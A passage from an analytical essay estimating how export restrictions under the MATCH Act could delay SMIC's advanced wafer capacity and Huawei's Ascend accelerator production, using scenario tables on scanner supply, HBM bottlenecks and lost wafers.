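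### Freezing capacity at 60,000 wafers

No public claim about the act's effect on Chinese production includes a delay in years. Supporters speak of obsolete machines or of China being unable to make chips "for years to come", but they don't specify a level of output or a date. Simple arithmetic can still show what a delay would depend on.

Suppose SMIC's advanced capacity is 60,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and is due to reach 80,000 a year later, roughly as Patel and colleagues forecast. A ban then freezes it at 60,000 until Chinese machines can add more. If those machines add 10,000 wafers a month of capacity each year from 2029, SMIC reaches 80,000 at the end of 2030, three years late. If they add 20,000 during 2028, SMIC reaches 80,000 at the end of that year, one year late.

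| What happens after the freeze | SMIC reaches 80,000 | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC finds ten suitable ASML scanners in storage or in older production | End of 2027 | None |
| Chinese machines add 20,000 during 2028 | End of 2028 | 1 year |
| Chinese machines add 10,000 a year from 2029 | End of 2030 | 3 years |
| The same, but poor servicing also costs SMIC 15 percent of its output during 2028 | End of 2031 | About 4 years |
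| Chinese machines add 10,000 a year, but only from 2032 | End of 2033 | 6 years |

Claims about delay most often leave out the first row. Ten scanners are about 3 percent of China's estimated fleet. Not all of the fleet is accurate enough for advanced chips, and SMIC would also need etching and inspection machines. But a government that cared enough about AI chips could probably find ten scanners, though China would then make fewer older chips or less memory.

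The one-year case requires about twenty Chinese scanners, each half as productive as an imported one, to be making 7 nm-class chips by the end of 2028, or to have freed the same capacity on ASML's machines. Aishengna's plans would just about cover this, but only if SMIC got every machine and the tests went well. The six-year case uses AI Futures Project's earliest date for large-scale use of Chinese scanners at 7 nm. It assumes that Chinese machines free no ASML scanners before then, which is probably too pessimistic.

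Another assumption in the example is that deliveries stop at the end of 2026. Unless the allies acted sooner, deliveries could continue until at least late August 2027 under the June version of the MATCH Act. By then, SMIC might have most of the machines it needed for 80,000. A freeze would then start from a higher level and affect later targets instead.

Those later targets could slip further. Suppose SMIC would have added another 20,000 wafers a month of capacity in 2028, reaching 100,000 by the end of that year. If Chinese machines instead let it add 10,000 a year from 2029, it would reach 100,000 at the end of 2032, four years late. A single number for the delay is therefore misleading unless Chinese machines can match the old rate of growth.

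The total number of wafers lost is often a more useful measure than the length of the delay. If SMIC would otherwise have stayed at 80,000 wafers a month after 2027, it loses about 600,000 wafers in the three-year delay and about 240,000 in the one-year delay, assuming that capacity changes evenly within each year. Even the larger loss is less than one year's production at 60,000 wafers a month.

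### Why accelerator output may not move

Fewer wafers don't necessarily mean fewer accelerators, because memory may be scarcer than logic dies. In a hypothetical example, Huawei wants to make 3 million accelerators a year. Without a ban, it would have enough logic dies at the end of 2027 but enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) only at the end of 2029.

| Effect of the ban | Enough logic | Enough HBM | 3 million accelerators a year | Delay |
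|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | End of 2027 | End of 2029 | End of 2029 | — |
| Logic one year late | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2029 | None |
| Logic three years late | End of 2030 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 | 1 year |
| Logic three years late, HBM two | End of 2030 | End of 2031 | End of 2031 | 2 years |

A ban can delay SMIC's wafer output by a year without delaying Huawei's accelerators if high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is what limits their production. If Ascend gets a third of SMIC's advanced wafers, freezing SMIC's total at 60,000 a month instead of 80,000 leaves Ascend with 20,000 a month instead of about 26,700. At 19 accelerators per wafer, that is enough logic for about 4.6 million Ascend 950s a year instead of 6.1 million. If Huawei has enough HBM for only 2 million, it will make 2 million in either case.

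The MATCH Act could change this by slowing the memory makers too. Every version of the Act would keep CXMT from buying new immersion scanners, and CXMT would need about 80 for the expansion analysts expect by 2030. The Act would probably affect CXMT's HBM output later than its total output, because CXMT can convert existing lines to HBM without more scanners.

Conversion requires machines that make the vertical connections through each memory die. The first version of the act named those machines and barred them from all of China, but the June version doesn't. Under that version, CXMT's access to them would depend partly on which of its factories American officials treat as restricted. Over the next two or three years, that decision could matter more for Huawei's accelerators than the rule on scanners for SMIC.

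A freeze on logic would still affect some products straight away. The Ascend 950PR doesn't use scarce HBM, so Huawei might have to make fewer of them, or fewer phone chips. The freeze would also matter more as Huawei's accelerators get larger. At the defect density used earlier, a million Ascend 980s a year would need about 26,700 wafers a month, because each one contains roughly six times as much logic as a 950. With only 20,000 wafers a month, Huawei could make about 750,000 a year, however much memory it had.
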